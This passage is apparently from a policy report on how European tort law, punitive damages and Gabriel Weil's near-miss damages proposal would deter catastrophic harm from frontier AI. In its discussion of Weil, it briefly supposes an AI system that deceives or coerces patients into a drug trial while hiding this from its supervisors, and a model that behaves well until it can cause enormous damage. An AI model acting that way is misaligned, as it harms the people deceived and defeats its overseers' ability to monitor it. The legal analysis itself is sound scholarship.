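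The hospital cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. It would have to rely on fault-based liability, supported by Decree 160/2026.

| Point in the case | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Italy's Decree 160/2026 | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the rules | Widow and hospital | Widow and hospital | Widow |
| Access to the developer's documents | None, because the chat service is not high-risk | Yes, if the claim is plausible | Yes, if the claim is plausible |
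| The developer's failure | Claimant proves a breach of a protective duty | Claimant proves a breach of the AI Act | Claimant proves a defect, or shows that one is likely if proof is excessively difficult |
| Effect of the failure on the model's output | Court presumes it if the conditions are met | Court presumes it, if the decree covers this developer | Court presumes it if the damage is typical of the defect |
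| The part this model played in the attack | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves it | Claimant shows at least that it is likely |

### The effect on deterrence

A presumption raises the probability that the developer pays without changing the amount, and it helps only with the point it covers. Suppose that under ordinary fault-based liability the widow must prove three points: that the developer was careless, that the missing fix made a difference, and that the model played a part in the attack. If she has an even chance of proving each, and these chances are independent, her chance of winning is one in eight.

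Suppose the court presumes the effect of the missing fix, and the developer rebuts this presumption one time in five. The claimant's chance of winning rises from 12.5% to 20%. If disclosure also raises her chances on the other two points to 70% each, she wins about 39% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rules could triple a developer's expected liability and still leave it more likely to win than lose. For comparison, the strictly liable developer in the previous section would need at least a two-in-three chance of paying the full €100bn before the €200m safeguard was worth buying.

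The effect also depends on how much proof a country's courts normally require. German judges generally have to be almost certain of a fact, whereas Italian civil courts usually accept causation that is more likely than not. In the earlier example, a safeguard would have prevented three in five disasters. Where courts require near certainty, a presumption of causation would change the outcome of every such case, because without it the claimant could not prove causation, and with it the developer could not prove that the disaster would have happened anyway.

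A court that accepts a 60% probability would find for the victims with or without the presumption. Italy's rule therefore probably adds less than the same rule would in Germany. The presumption would still matter if nobody could estimate the odds, which is quite likely with frontier AI.

None of the rules can help if the evidence no longer exists. The widow has to connect the attack to a particular model, perhaps through the criminal's computer or the developer's records of his account. If he had downloaded a model's weights and run it on his own machine, the developer would have no record of the conversation. The new Product Liability Directive requires disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and unlike the withdrawn proposal, it has no rule of its own on preserving evidence.

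This could give a developer a reason to delete logs sooner or to avoid putting safety concerns in writing. The European Commission instead expected its proposal to lead companies to keep better records, because the provider of a high-risk system could avoid the presumption if the claimant had good enough evidence. But this exception would not have applied to an ordinary chat service. If frontier developers kept better records, it would be mainly because of the AI Act or because they hoped the records would clear them.

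The presumptions may also matter less after a catastrophe than after a small accident. If thousands of people died, prosecutors and parliamentary inquiries would investigate, and they have much stronger powers to obtain documents than a claimant's lawyer. Their findings might prove negligence without any presumption. Claimants would still need help proving causation, since even an investigator with every document may be unable to explain why the model behaved as it did.

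### Too weak or too strong?

Critics who find presumptions too weak, such as Duffourc, point out that claimants must first establish fault. This is a serious problem in cases involving frontier models, because a developer might run every test that experts recommend and still release a model with a dangerous tendency that the tests missed. No one would have been careless, so there would be no fault for a presumption to connect to the disaster.

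The new Product Liability Directive partly answers this criticism because a product can be defective even if nobody was careless. But the claimant still has to show that a defect is at least likely, and nobody has settled how safe people are entitled to expect a frontier model to be. The developer may also be able to defend itself by showing that the defect was undiscoverable.

Businesses that responded to the consultation on the withdrawn directive, particularly small companies, were fairly open to easing the burden of proof but warned against shifting it completely. The European Commission agreed that a full reversal could hold back innovation, and chose rebuttable presumptions as the least intrusive option. Agenda Digitale described the rules in Italy's draft decree as markedly favourable to the injured party.

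The case against presumptions is strongest when a company has broken a rule that may have had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a developer's risk assessment was incomplete and someone later used its model to help carry out an attack. To rebut a presumption of causation, the developer would have to show that the attack would have happened even with a complete assessment. It may not be able to explain its model's behaviour well enough to do so, and could then owe billions for a disaster it did not cause. Competitors with equally incomplete assessments would pay nothing because their models happened not to be used in the attack.

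The withdrawn directive partly guarded against this by requiring that the duty be intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred and that the fault be reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The summaries of Italy's decree mention neither condition, so the objection is stronger there, unless judges add similar limits. But a developer can avoid the presumption altogether by complying with the AI Act. And as long as many victims never sue or cannot identify the model responsible, making a careless developer pay in a few doubtful cases partly offsets the many cases in which it pays nothing.

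## Why do European courts rarely award punitive damages, and what does that do to deterrence?

Punitive damages require a defendant to pay more than the victim lost. American courts sometimes award them when a defendant has behaved outrageously. Economists have a different argument for them, that the extra money can make up for the cases in which wrongdoers pay nothing. Most European courts refuse on principle to award them. Ungerer, in *German Law's Dilemma with Punitive Damages*, explains that the German Civil Code entitles victims to full compensation for their actual losses but does not let them end up richer. A hospital that spends €30m rebuilding its systems after a cyberattack can therefore claim €30m from a liable AI developer, whether the developer made an honest mistake or ignored a warning to protect a launch date.

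### Germany's objections

In the leading German case, a Californian court had ordered a man to pay someone he had sexually abused $150,260 for treatment and placement, $200,000 for pain and suffering, and $400,000 in punitive damages. When the victim asked the German courts to enforce the judgment, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in June 1992 that the $350,260 of compensation was enforceable. It refused to enforce any of the punitive damages because they were contrary to German public policy.

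The court reasoned that punishment belongs to the criminal law, where fines go to the state and the constitution protects the accused. In its view, a private claimant should not be rewarded for acting as a prosecutor, and damages must be proportionate to the loss. Enforcing awards like this one would also expose defendants to liability they could neither calculate nor insure, and foreign claimants could recover far more from assets in Germany than German victims with worse injuries could.

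Some of these objections are weaker when the defendant is a frontier developer. A company worth hundreds of billions can absorb an unpredictable award more easily than an individual can, and no claimant gets a windfall if the money goes to the state. The objection that punitive damages punish without criminal safeguards is harder to answer. If a court used the presumptions in the previous section to punish as well as compensate, it could punish a company for something nobody had proved.

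German judges have made one notable departure of their own. Since 1994, the Federal Court of Justice has held that when a tabloid invades someone's privacy for profit, damages must counteract that profit motive. Princess Caroline of Monaco received DM180,000 in 1996, and Princess Madeleine of Sweden received €400,000 in 2009. Ungerer thinks these awards still fit the compensation principle because they remain tied to the victim's suffering and the publisher's profit, but *U.S. Punitive Damages Before German Courts* finds penal elements within German civil law. On either view, an award of €400,000 would not influence a frontier developer's safety budget.

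### Italy, Ireland and EU law

Italian courts used to take the German view. In 2007 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, refused to enforce a $1m Alabama judgment over a defective motorcycle helmet. In 2012 it refused to enforce an $8m Massachusetts award to an injured worker. The Massachusetts judgment did not mention punitive damages, but the Italian judges thought the award was so large that it must be punitive.

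The court changed its position in July 2017, in another helmet case. It accepted that civil liability also serves to deter and to punish, so punitive damages are not inherently incompatible with Italian law (translated in Venchiarutti, 2018, *The Recognition of Punitive Damages in Italy*). Italian courts can enforce a foreign award of punitive damages if the foreign law expressly allowed them in that kind of case, made them foreseeable and limited their amount. The court did not enforce any punitive damages in this case because it found that the American judgment contained none. It also did not give Italian courts a general power to award them, which would require legislation.

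Ireland is the clearest exception within the EU, because its common law allows exemplary damages, another name for punitive damages. In 1991 the Irish Supreme Court upheld an award of £1,500 against a teachers' union that had kept pupils of a strike-bound school from attending neighbouring schools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Dublin subsidiaries, but under the Rome II regulation, someone injured in Spain who sued them in Dublin would normally receive damages under Spanish rather than Irish law.

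EU law generally lets member states decide whether to allow punitive damages. The leading judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), is *María Auxiliadora Arjona Camacho v Securitas Seguridad España, SA* (2015), which concerned a security guard whose employer had dismissed her because she was a woman. The relevant directive requires penalties for discrimination to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Spanish court asked whether it therefore had to award punitive damages. The CJEU answered that full compensation was enough where national law had no punitive damages, but that member states could choose to allow them. In 2017 it accepted a Polish rule that let owners of intellectual property claim twice the normal licence fee. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU decides that punitive damages are not contrary to Directive 2004/48* explains that the relevant EU directive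 set only minimum standards.

In some areas the EU has gone further and banned punitive damages, as in its 2014 directive on competition damages. In December 2023, in case C-667/21, the CJEU held that compensation under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, must fully cover the damage but has no deterrent or punitive purpose. The seriousness of the company's fault therefore does not increase the amount. The GDPR leaves punishment to administrative fines, and the AI Act takes a similar approach.

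Recital 32 of Rome II allows a European court applying foreign law to treat punitive damages "of an excessive nature" as contrary to its own public policy. If Californian law governed a claim in Germany, an American developer could probably rely on this. It could not use the recital to escape a judgment at home, so the possibility of punitive damages in American courts still affects its incentives.

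### France's penalty for profitable wrongdoing

France has found a way to punish companies in civil proceedings without enriching the victim. In May 2025 its official journal, the JORF, published *LOI n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025), which added Article 1254 to the Civil Code. A court that finds someone liable for breaching a legal or contractual duty in their professional activity can also impose a civil penalty if the following conditions hold:

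- The wrongdoer deliberately committed a fault in order to make an undue gain or saving.
- The breach harmed several people or organisations in a similar situation.
- The public prosecutor asks for the penalty or, in the administrative courts, the government does.

The court sets the penalty in proportion to the seriousness of the fault and the profit from it, up to five times that profit for a company. The money goes to a fund that finances class actions. If the company also receives an administrative or criminal fine for the same facts, the total cannot exceed the highest of the maximums that apply. Nobody can insure against the penalty, and it covers only conduct after the law's publication on 2 May 2025.

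Article 1254 could apply to a frontier developer. In the previous section's example, the developer postponed a fix to avoid delaying a launch, and a criminal then used its model to attack a hospital. If the attack had shut down several French hospitals, the requirement of several similar victims would be easy to meet. The prosecutor would have more trouble showing that the company deliberately breached a duty, rather than deliberately took a risk it believed acceptable. An email showing that a manager knew the fix was compulsory and postponed it anyway would probably be enough.

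The ceiling depends on the profit, not the harm. If launching on time earned the developer €300m, the penalty could reach €1.5bn, even if the victims lost only €30m. But the company might argue that it made no profit, since several frontier developers spend more than they earn. The text refers to the profit drawn from the fault, so a court could still count the extra revenue from the launch.

The ceiling is far too low to deter developers from risking a rare disaster. In the worked example, skipping the safeguard saves €200m a year, so the maximum penalty of five times the saving is €1bn. That cancels out the saving only if the developer has to pay it in at least one case in five. If the developer paid only after a catastrophe, which has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the penalty would have to be 200 times the saving.

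Pernot, Linais and Vitte (2026), in *Litigation 2026*, a guide by practising lawyers, raise other doubts about the penalty. Prosecutors will not hear about every dispute and may lack the time to intervene, so the penalty may appear only in a few prominent trials. Because the company's profit limits the penalty, a company that endangers people for a small profit would face only a small penalty. France could also have difficulty collecting the money from an American developer, because California's statute on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties. It would probably have to rely on the developer's assets in Europe.

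### How large would a deterrent award have to be?

Economists' remedy for wrongdoers who escape liability is to increase the award in the cases that victims win. In the notation used earlier, a is the probability that a court holds the developer liable after an accident, and h is the harm. If the award is D, the developer expects to pay a × D per accident. For this to equal the harm, the award has to be

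D = h / a

If the developer pays in one case out of four, a is 0.25 and the award must be four times the harm. A quarter of the award is compensation and the rest is punitive damages. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article by the law professor Richard Craswell, uses the same one-in-four figure and calls the rule the "multiplier principle". Versions of the rule go back to the eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria.

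In one American case, two guests sued a motel that had rented them a room infested with bedbugs, and a jury gave each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. A federal appeals court upheld the awards in 2003. Posner wrote in the judgment that most guests with a few bites would never bother to sue, so compensation alone would have let the motel keep renting out infested rooms at a profit.

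Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, however badly the injurer behaved, deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They would not have awarded any for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because the tanker's owner was known. Calandrillo (2012) criticises American courts for requiring outrageous conduct. He argues that a defendant who has escaped liability before should pay extra even if it did nothing shocking, and that a huge award based on moral offence alone can deter too much and raise prices.

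In the worked example, a strictly liable developer that paid in only one case in four would save €75m in expected damages by buying the €200m safeguard. Raising the award from €100bn to €400bn would increase the saving to €300m, so the developer would buy the safeguard, provided it could pay €400bn. A developer with €50bn would pay €50bn under either award. The table shows its expected payment per accident.

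| Harm | Expected payment if courts award compensation only | Expected payment if courts award four times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| €1bn | €0.25bn | €1bn |
| €10bn | €2.5bn | €10bn |
| €100bn | €12.5bn | €12.5bn |

European courts' reluctance to award punitive damages weakens deterrence most for accidents whose damages a developer could pay several times over. It does not weaken deterrence of a disaster for which compensation alone would bankrupt the company.

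A fault rule needs a smaller damages multiplier than strict liability does if a careless developer must pay even for accidents that the safeguard would not have prevented. With a one-in-four chance of being held liable, an award of €160bn would then persuade the developer to buy the safeguard, compared with about €267bn under strict liability. Most companies could not pay even €160bn.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

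In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. He proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

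One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part without telling its human supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to complete a task, and its developer could not have known in advance that the harm would stay small.

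Weil explains how to calculate the award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant would receive ordinary compensation and a punitive sum, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could practically compensate, judged at the time the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is this claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the system. Dividing one by the other gives the claimant's share.
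- EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the uncompensable risk, and EA is the average for all compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Weil imagines a system that creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued each of 8 billion lives at €3m and ignored future generations, extinction would cost €24,000 trillion, and N would be a millionth of that, or €24bn. If the trial caused €20m of compensable harm in total, a patient who lost €1m would receive €1.2bn in punitive damages. If the link between her kind of injury and the extinction risk were half as strong as average, she would receive €600m.

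The same method could change the decision of the strictly liable developer with €50bn in assets, which refused the safeguard because it ignored the €50bn of harm it could not pay for. At a 0.5% annual risk, this ignored harm averages €250m a year, and the safeguard would reduce it to €100m. Suppose near misses lead to a successful claim once every four years on average, with or without the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the developer should pay punitive damages of €1bn per claim, or €250m a year on average. With it, the developer should pay €400m per claim, or €100m a year. The safeguard would then save €150m a year in punitive damages and €150m in ordinary damages, which is more than its €200m cost, so the developer would buy it.

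This calculation works only if the award reflects how rarely near misses happen. Weil's post defines CT as expected harm, which does this, but it later suggests basing CT on the harm the system actually did. The award would then be only €250m per near miss, or €100m with the safeguard. The safeguard would save €37.5m a year in punitive damages and €187.5m in total, so the developer would again refuse it.

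### Objections to the proposal

The calculation also requires courts to estimate N, which nobody knows how to do reliably. If one expert put the risk of extinction at one in a million and another put it at one in 10,000, the total award in the clinical trial case would be either €24bn or €2.4tn. Both sides would have strong reasons to hire experts whose estimates favoured them.

Weil accepts that N may have no single correct value. He suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then testing how likely the system is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it if it could. The result would be a minimum estimate, and a jury would choose a figure from the range of estimates a reasonable person could have made before the release.

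Errors in estimating catastrophic risk could be a thousand times larger than errors in the uncertain figures courts already handle, such as an injured child's future earnings, and an award that is right on average gives little guidance to a company facing one trial. More importantly for incentives, the estimates have to respond to safety measures. If experts could not tell a developer with a safeguard from one without it, both would pay the same punitive damages, which would still discourage the release of dangerous models but would not reward the safeguard.

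American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2m punitive award for $4,000 of harm from a repainted car. In 2003 it held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In 2007 it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. The patient's award would be 1,200 times her compensation, and almost all of it would be for danger to other people. The bedbug award, at 37 times, shows that judges allow exceptions when the harm is small and easy to hide. Weil's awards would probably still need a new statute, and perhaps a new interpretation of the constitution.

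The proposal would be even harder to adopt in Europe. German courts would reject it, and Italy's condition that foreign awards must be foreseeable and limited would probably rule it out there. A European legislature could pay the money into a public fund, as France does, which would stop people from seeking out small injuries in the hope of a billion-euro award. But victims would then have less reason to sue, so the state might have to bring the cases. A payment this large might also count as a criminal penalty under human rights law, which would require stronger protections for the company.

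It is also unclear who would pay if the developer could not. France prohibits insurance against its civil penalty, and many American states prohibit insurance against punitive damages. Without insurance, a small developer could go bankrupt over a near miss, and any part of the award above its assets would not deter it. An insurer might demand better safety, but it would have to price a risk that no one can measure. At a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil still proposed combining punitive damages for uninsurable risks with compulsory liability insurance that grows with a model's capabilities.

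The most worrying objection for safety is that developers might suppress near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could pay injured people to keep quiet, keep its model out of situations where small failures would be visible, or train the model not to deceive patients in clinical trials. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a real danger, but answers that the EP term should be weighted heavily, so that the largest awards go to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If courts could measure EP, that would help with the training example but not with secrecy.

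His formula also does not work for a danger that gives no warning. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier victims and so no punitive damages. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. That is a good argument for charging developers for the risk, but it does not show that lawsuits over near misses would make them pay the right amount.

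### Do punitive damages deter companies?

American evidence on whether punitive damages deter harm is thin and disputed. In 1998 the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared the few states that do not allow them, such as Nebraska and Washington, with the rest on outcomes including chemical accidents, releases of toxic substances and accidental deaths. The states with punitive damages were no safer, and he concluded that the awards imposed large costs on business without any measurable benefit.

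Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, replied in the same journal that Viscusi's method could not have detected an effect of a plausible size. Comparing states also has the same weakness as Bertolini's comparison of Europe with America. A chemical company with plants in Nebraska and Iowa may base its safety standards for both on Iowa's law, so the comparison would show no difference even if punitive damages had made both plants safer.

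Punitive damages are also uncommon in the United States, which makes any effect hard to find. Landes and Posner reported in 1986 that such awards appeared to be rare outside cases of intentional wrongdoing. Justice Department surveys of the country's 75 largest counties found that juries awarded punitive damages to about 6% of winning plaintiffs in both 1992 and 2001, with a median award of $50,000. Polinsky warned in 1997 that figures like these leave out settlements, in which a defendant may pay more because it fears a punitive award.

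Viscusi's findings therefore do not show that punitive damages fail to deter, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a large effect. They also concern accidents that happen every year. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so no study can compare how often such catastrophes happen in places with and without punitive damages.

A later experiment, which Viscusi published in 2000, may matter more for AI. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. They were no more lenient if the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the lives it would save, and they tended to impose a larger penalty if the company had put a higher value on each life. A frontier developer that wrote down its estimate of a catastrophe and then decided that a €200m safeguard was not worth buying could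 expect similar treatment from a jury, which gives it another reason to keep such concerns out of writing. Professional judges, who usually decide civil cases in Europe, might react differently, but this experiment did not test them.

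## Which catastrophic losses would no claimant in Europe be able to recover?

Even full compensation covers only losses that the law recognises, and only if someone entitled to claim them is there to do so. Many losses in a catastrophe fail one of these tests, and the share that fails tends to grow with the size of the disaster.

### What a death costs the person responsible

A person who is killed instantly receives nothing for the life they lost. Italy's Court of Cassation confirmed this in 2015, when it refused to let heirs claim for that loss. In Italy, as in Germany and Spain, the claims belong mainly to close relatives, who can recover the financial support the victim would have given them and a sum for their grief. The new Product Liability Directive (Council of the EU, 2024) lets member states decide how to calculate compensation and whether to allow any for grief.

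Spain has a statutory tariff for road deaths. The Instituto de Actuarios Españoles (2026), the actuaries' professional body, says it is also used for other kinds of accident. In the version reproduced by Fundación MAPFRE, an insurer's foundation, a spouse married for up to 15 years receives €111,194 if the victim was aged up to 67. Each child aged up to 14 receives the same, and each parent of a victim over 30 receives €49,419. The amounts follow inflation, and the Dirección General de Seguros y Fondos de Pensiones' *Resolución de 3 de febrero de 2026* (2026) raised them by 2.9% for 2026. Dependants also receive compensation for lost support. Under the consolidated law in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2004), this is about €212,000 for a 40-year-old widowed after 16 years of marriage to someone with a net income of €24,000.

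German grief awards are much smaller. The Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2023), accepted €10,000 per relative as a guide, but this is not a ceiling, according to an appeal judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), Bavaria's legal database. The amount depends on how much the relative suffers and how badly the wrongdoer behaved. Awards run from about €10,000 to €15,000, according to GDV, the German insurers' association. Inflation should lift the starting point above €12,000, according to a paper for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law. The law presumes that spouses, parents and children were close to the victim, but others have to prove it. In its *Endurteil v. 19.12.2025* (2025), LG Amberg, a Bavarian court, dismissed a woman's claim for the death of her friend.

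Italian courts award the most of the three. Many of them follow the tables of the Osservatorio sulla giustizia civile di Milano (2024), a group of judges and lawyers. The tables give between €195,552 and €391,103 for the loss of a parent, child or spouse.

Governments put a much higher price on a death when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or the wages they will give up, for a slightly lower risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay €80 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay €8m to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a similar figure for the EU, $8.4m in 2022 dollars. The Spanish Dirección General de Tráfico's *Las principales cifras de la siniestralidad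 vial en España 2024* (2026) puts the cost of a road death at only about a quarter as much, €2,071,009, including medical and administrative costs.

To see how far awards fall short, suppose an AI disaster kills 10,000 people who each leave a spouse of 16 years, two young children and both parents. Each family is assumed to lose €400,000 in support, whatever the country. The calculation uses €12,000 per relative for German grief awards and the two ends of the Milan range for Italian ones.

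| Basis | Grief awards per death | Total per death | Total for 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| German awards | €60,000 | €0.46m | €4.6bn |
| Spanish awards | €434,000 | €0.83m | €8.3bn |
| Italian awards, lowest | €978,000 | €1.38m | €13.8bn |
| Italian awards, highest | €1,956,000 | €2.36m | €23.6bn |
| Spanish official cost of a road death | n/a | €2.07m | €20.7bn |
| OECD value for the EU | n/a | about €8m | about €80bn |

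If the harm is valued at the OECD figure, awards fall short of it by about €75bn in Germany, €72bn in Spain and between €56bn and €66bn in Italy. If it is valued at Spain's own figure, Spanish awards cover 40% of it and the highest Italian awards cover all of it.

The choice of value affects whether the gap matters for the safeguard in the worked example, which costs €200m a year and cuts the annual chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.2%. At the OECD value, the reduction in expected deaths is worth €240m a year, so society should want the safeguard. Buying it would cut a strictly liable developer's expected liability by €14m a year under German awards and €71m under the highest Italian awards, both less than it costs. At the Spanish value, the deaths alone would not justify the safeguard. The OECD's figure rests on a much larger body of studies than a single national estimate, but the OECD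 calls it a starting point, and its 2012 estimate for the EU, updated for inflation and income growth, was only $5.1m.

The family in this calculation would also receive a relatively large award. Under the Spanish tariff, the death of an 85-year-old widow with one child over 30 would lead to a basic grief award of about €25,000, before any increase for the child being the only claimant. The OECD advises against giving older people's lives a lower value, so 10,000 such deaths would still count as an €80bn loss, against about €250m in basic grief awards. A pandemic that mainly killed elderly people could leave a similar gap.

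Deaths in the same family also remove claimants. If both parents and their two children die at the same time in Germany, hardly anyone is left to claim lost support. The four grandparents can each claim about €12,000 for their own son or daughter, but would have to prove an especially close relationship to claim for the grandchildren. The developer might owe about €48,000 plus some funeral costs for four deaths, roughly a tenth of what it would owe if only one parent died.

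Compensation for a death can be lower than for a severe injury. For the most severe permanent injury, the Spanish tariff awards a very young child about €454,000, plus the cost of care and lost earnings. If the child dies, the two parents receive about €173,000 between them in basic grief awards.

Awards like these make sense as compensation for the family. Relatives need to replace the lost income, and a modest sum acknowledges their grief. Few people would insure their own lives for €8m, since they could never spend the money. But a developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, and European civil law generally sets that amount equal to what the family receives.

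### Money lost when nothing is broken

When infrastructure fails, most of the cost may fall on people whose property is undamaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. German law does not list wealth as such among the interests it protects, so careless defendants usually don't have to compensate this kind of loss.

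The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule in 1958 to a factory that had to stop work after an excavator cut the cable supplying its power, and the factory could not recover its lost production. In 1964 the same court did compensate a poultry farmer when a power failure ruined the eggs in his incubators, because the eggs were his property. The court still draws this distinction, and in December 2014 it rejected a claim by the operator of a motorway rest area that lost its customers when a lorry damaged a bridge and the authorities closed the road.

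After an AI-assisted attack on the German grid, a steelworks could therefore claim for a ruined furnace and for the production lost during repairs. A neighbouring factory whose machines stopped but were not damaged would normally get nothing. If a blackout cost €30bn and only €3bn of that involved damaged property, the safeguard from the worked example would save a strictly liable developer €9m a year instead of €90m.

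German law has two exceptions to its rule against compensating pure economic loss. A defendant who deliberately harms others in a way that offends good morals must compensate any loss, and the courts treat harm as deliberate if the defendant foresaw it and went ahead anyway. A defendant may also owe compensation for breaching a statute meant to protect people from that type of loss. It is not yet clear whether the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models protect individual businesses, and a court might well decide that they protect only the public. French law is more generous, because its general clause does not exclude pure economic loss. But the claimant must still show that the loss was a direct and certain result of the fault, which is harder for a supplier's supplier than for the factory that lost its power.

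The German rule has an economic defence. The legal scholar William Bishop argued in 1982 that one firm's lost sales are often another's gain, so making a defendant pay for them would overstate the harm to society. Drivers who could not reach the closed rest area, for example, presumably bought their coffee at another one. This argument works well for a single severed cable but badly for a blackout across a whole country, where no rival is open to take the business, although factories can make up some of the lost production later. The case for the rule is therefore weakest for the largest losses, though letting millions of businesses sue over one event is also a practical worry.

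The recitals of the new Product Liability Directive exclude pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim, though people can still pursue these under other laws. Under the directive, a worker injured in a cyberattack can claim lost wages, but one whose employer shuts down because of the attack cannot. A victim who can restore deleted files from a back-up at no cost has no material loss. The directive also excludes data used professionally, so an attack that wiped the records of every hospital and payroll office in Europe might cause very few losses that it covers.

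Under the directive, claims also expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to show. This should rarely matter for a sudden disaster, but it could for damage that builds up over a decade.

### The cost of the public response

A government facing a catastrophe would pay for rescue workers, emergency shelters, vaccines and support for people who could not work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the EU lent 19 member states €98.4bn through one scheme, SURE, mainly to help them pay for short-time work. If a disease made with an AI model's help escaped from a laboratory, European countries would probably spend similar sums.

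Part of this spending can be recovered through the victims' claims. When a German public health insurer pays to treat an injured person, the victim's claim for the cost of treatment passes to the insurer, which can sue the person responsible, including under the Product Liability Directive. But the insurer can claim only what the patient could have claimed, which excludes the cost of vaccinating healthy people or closing schools to protect others. In an epidemic, these measures could cost more than treatment.

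Public authorities sometimes recover the cost of a response directly. In 1963 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a municipality charge the railway for fighting a forest fire started by sparks from a locomotive, because the municipal fire brigade had also been doing the railway's job. Many regional laws now let authorities charge people who cause an emergency deliberately or through gross negligence. These rules were written for fires and chemical spills, and a court would have to interpret them very broadly to make a software company pay for a national lockdown. There would be a government with records of its costs and the money to sue, but it would lack a legal basis for the claim.

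### Harm to everyone and to no one in particular

Some harms to society are not losses to particular people. Suppose AI models flood a country with forged videos before an election, and afterwards fewer citizens believe the result, trust the courts or think voting is worthwhile. The country may be governed much worse for years. But no citizen can point to a personal injury that differs from everyone else's, or say how much money would compensate for it.

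In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the EU to close this gap through the AI Liability Directive. Its position paper, *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023), proposed that EU law define systemic and immaterial harms and make them recoverable in every member state. Fernandez pointed out that risks that are small in each incident can add up to severe damage to a community or to society as a whole. The Commission's proposal left national law to decide which damage was recoverable, so even a victim of discrimination by a credit-scoring system might have a claim in one country and none in another.

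The credit-scoring example is easier because a particular person was refused a loan. The position paper refers to the European Parliament's concept of significant immaterial harm, which requires considerable detriment to the affected person, an objective and demonstrable impairment of their interests, and economic loss. A voter's loss of faith in elections would not meet that test. The paper also barely addresses who would sue for systemic harm and where the money would go.

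Legislators can turn some diffuse harms into individual ones by giving each person a right, as the GDPR does for personal data. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about a leak of Facebook users' details, that losing control of one's data counts as damage even if nobody misuses it. It suggested that €100 could be a suitable amount. The leak affected about six million people in Germany, so if all of them claimed that amount, Facebook's owner, Meta, would owe €600m for a harm that few of them had noticed. A right not to have one's trust in institutions eroded is much harder to imagine, because trust can fall for good reasons, including accurate reporting.

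Collective actions do not make these losses recoverable. Under a 2020 EU directive on representative actions, approved bodies such as consumer associations can sue on behalf of many people, including over breaches of the AI Act. This helps with losses too small for anyone to pursue alone, like the €500 losses in the earlier example. But the action only adds up individual claims, and the association has no larger claim of its own, so 20 million people who have each lost nothing that a court recognises have a combined claim of zero.

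Under the same directive, an association can still seek an order to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer suffered a loss. Such an order could be useful against a developer that broke the AI Act in a way that harmed consumers, but it does not add to the damages the developer expects to pay.

### Extinction and people not yet born

After human extinction, there would be no relatives to sue, no court to hear a claim and no developer to pay, so a developer's expected liability for it is zero. Liability for extinction itself therefore gives developers no incentive to prevent it, which is why Weil wants to charge them in advance through smaller cases.

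A developer's owners and staff do not want to die either, so they have a reason to avoid a catastrophe even without liability. This restrains them, but only weakly when the risk looks small. They would share the danger with eight billion other people while keeping most of the profit, so they could rationally accept a chance of disaster that the rest of humanity would refuse. A company that believes a competitor will build the same system anyway may also think that holding back would not make its staff safer.

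A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would present a milder version of the same problem. Survivors might have valid claims, but the courts that could hear them might not be working.

Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the births prevented in the first century alone would outnumber the people alive now. People disagree about whether this is an additional harm. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that there is no moral reason to create people just because they would be happy, which suggests that nobody loses by never being born. Others regard the lost future as the worst part of extinction. Civil law does not need to settle the question, because people who are never born cannot sue.

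Under German law, a child born after a parent is killed can claim lost support only if already conceived at the time of the killing. In the appeal decided by OLG München's *Endurteil v. 05.08.2021* (2021), the claimant argued that a child in the womb at that time should also be entitled to bereavement money. Nobody in the case argued this for children not yet conceived.

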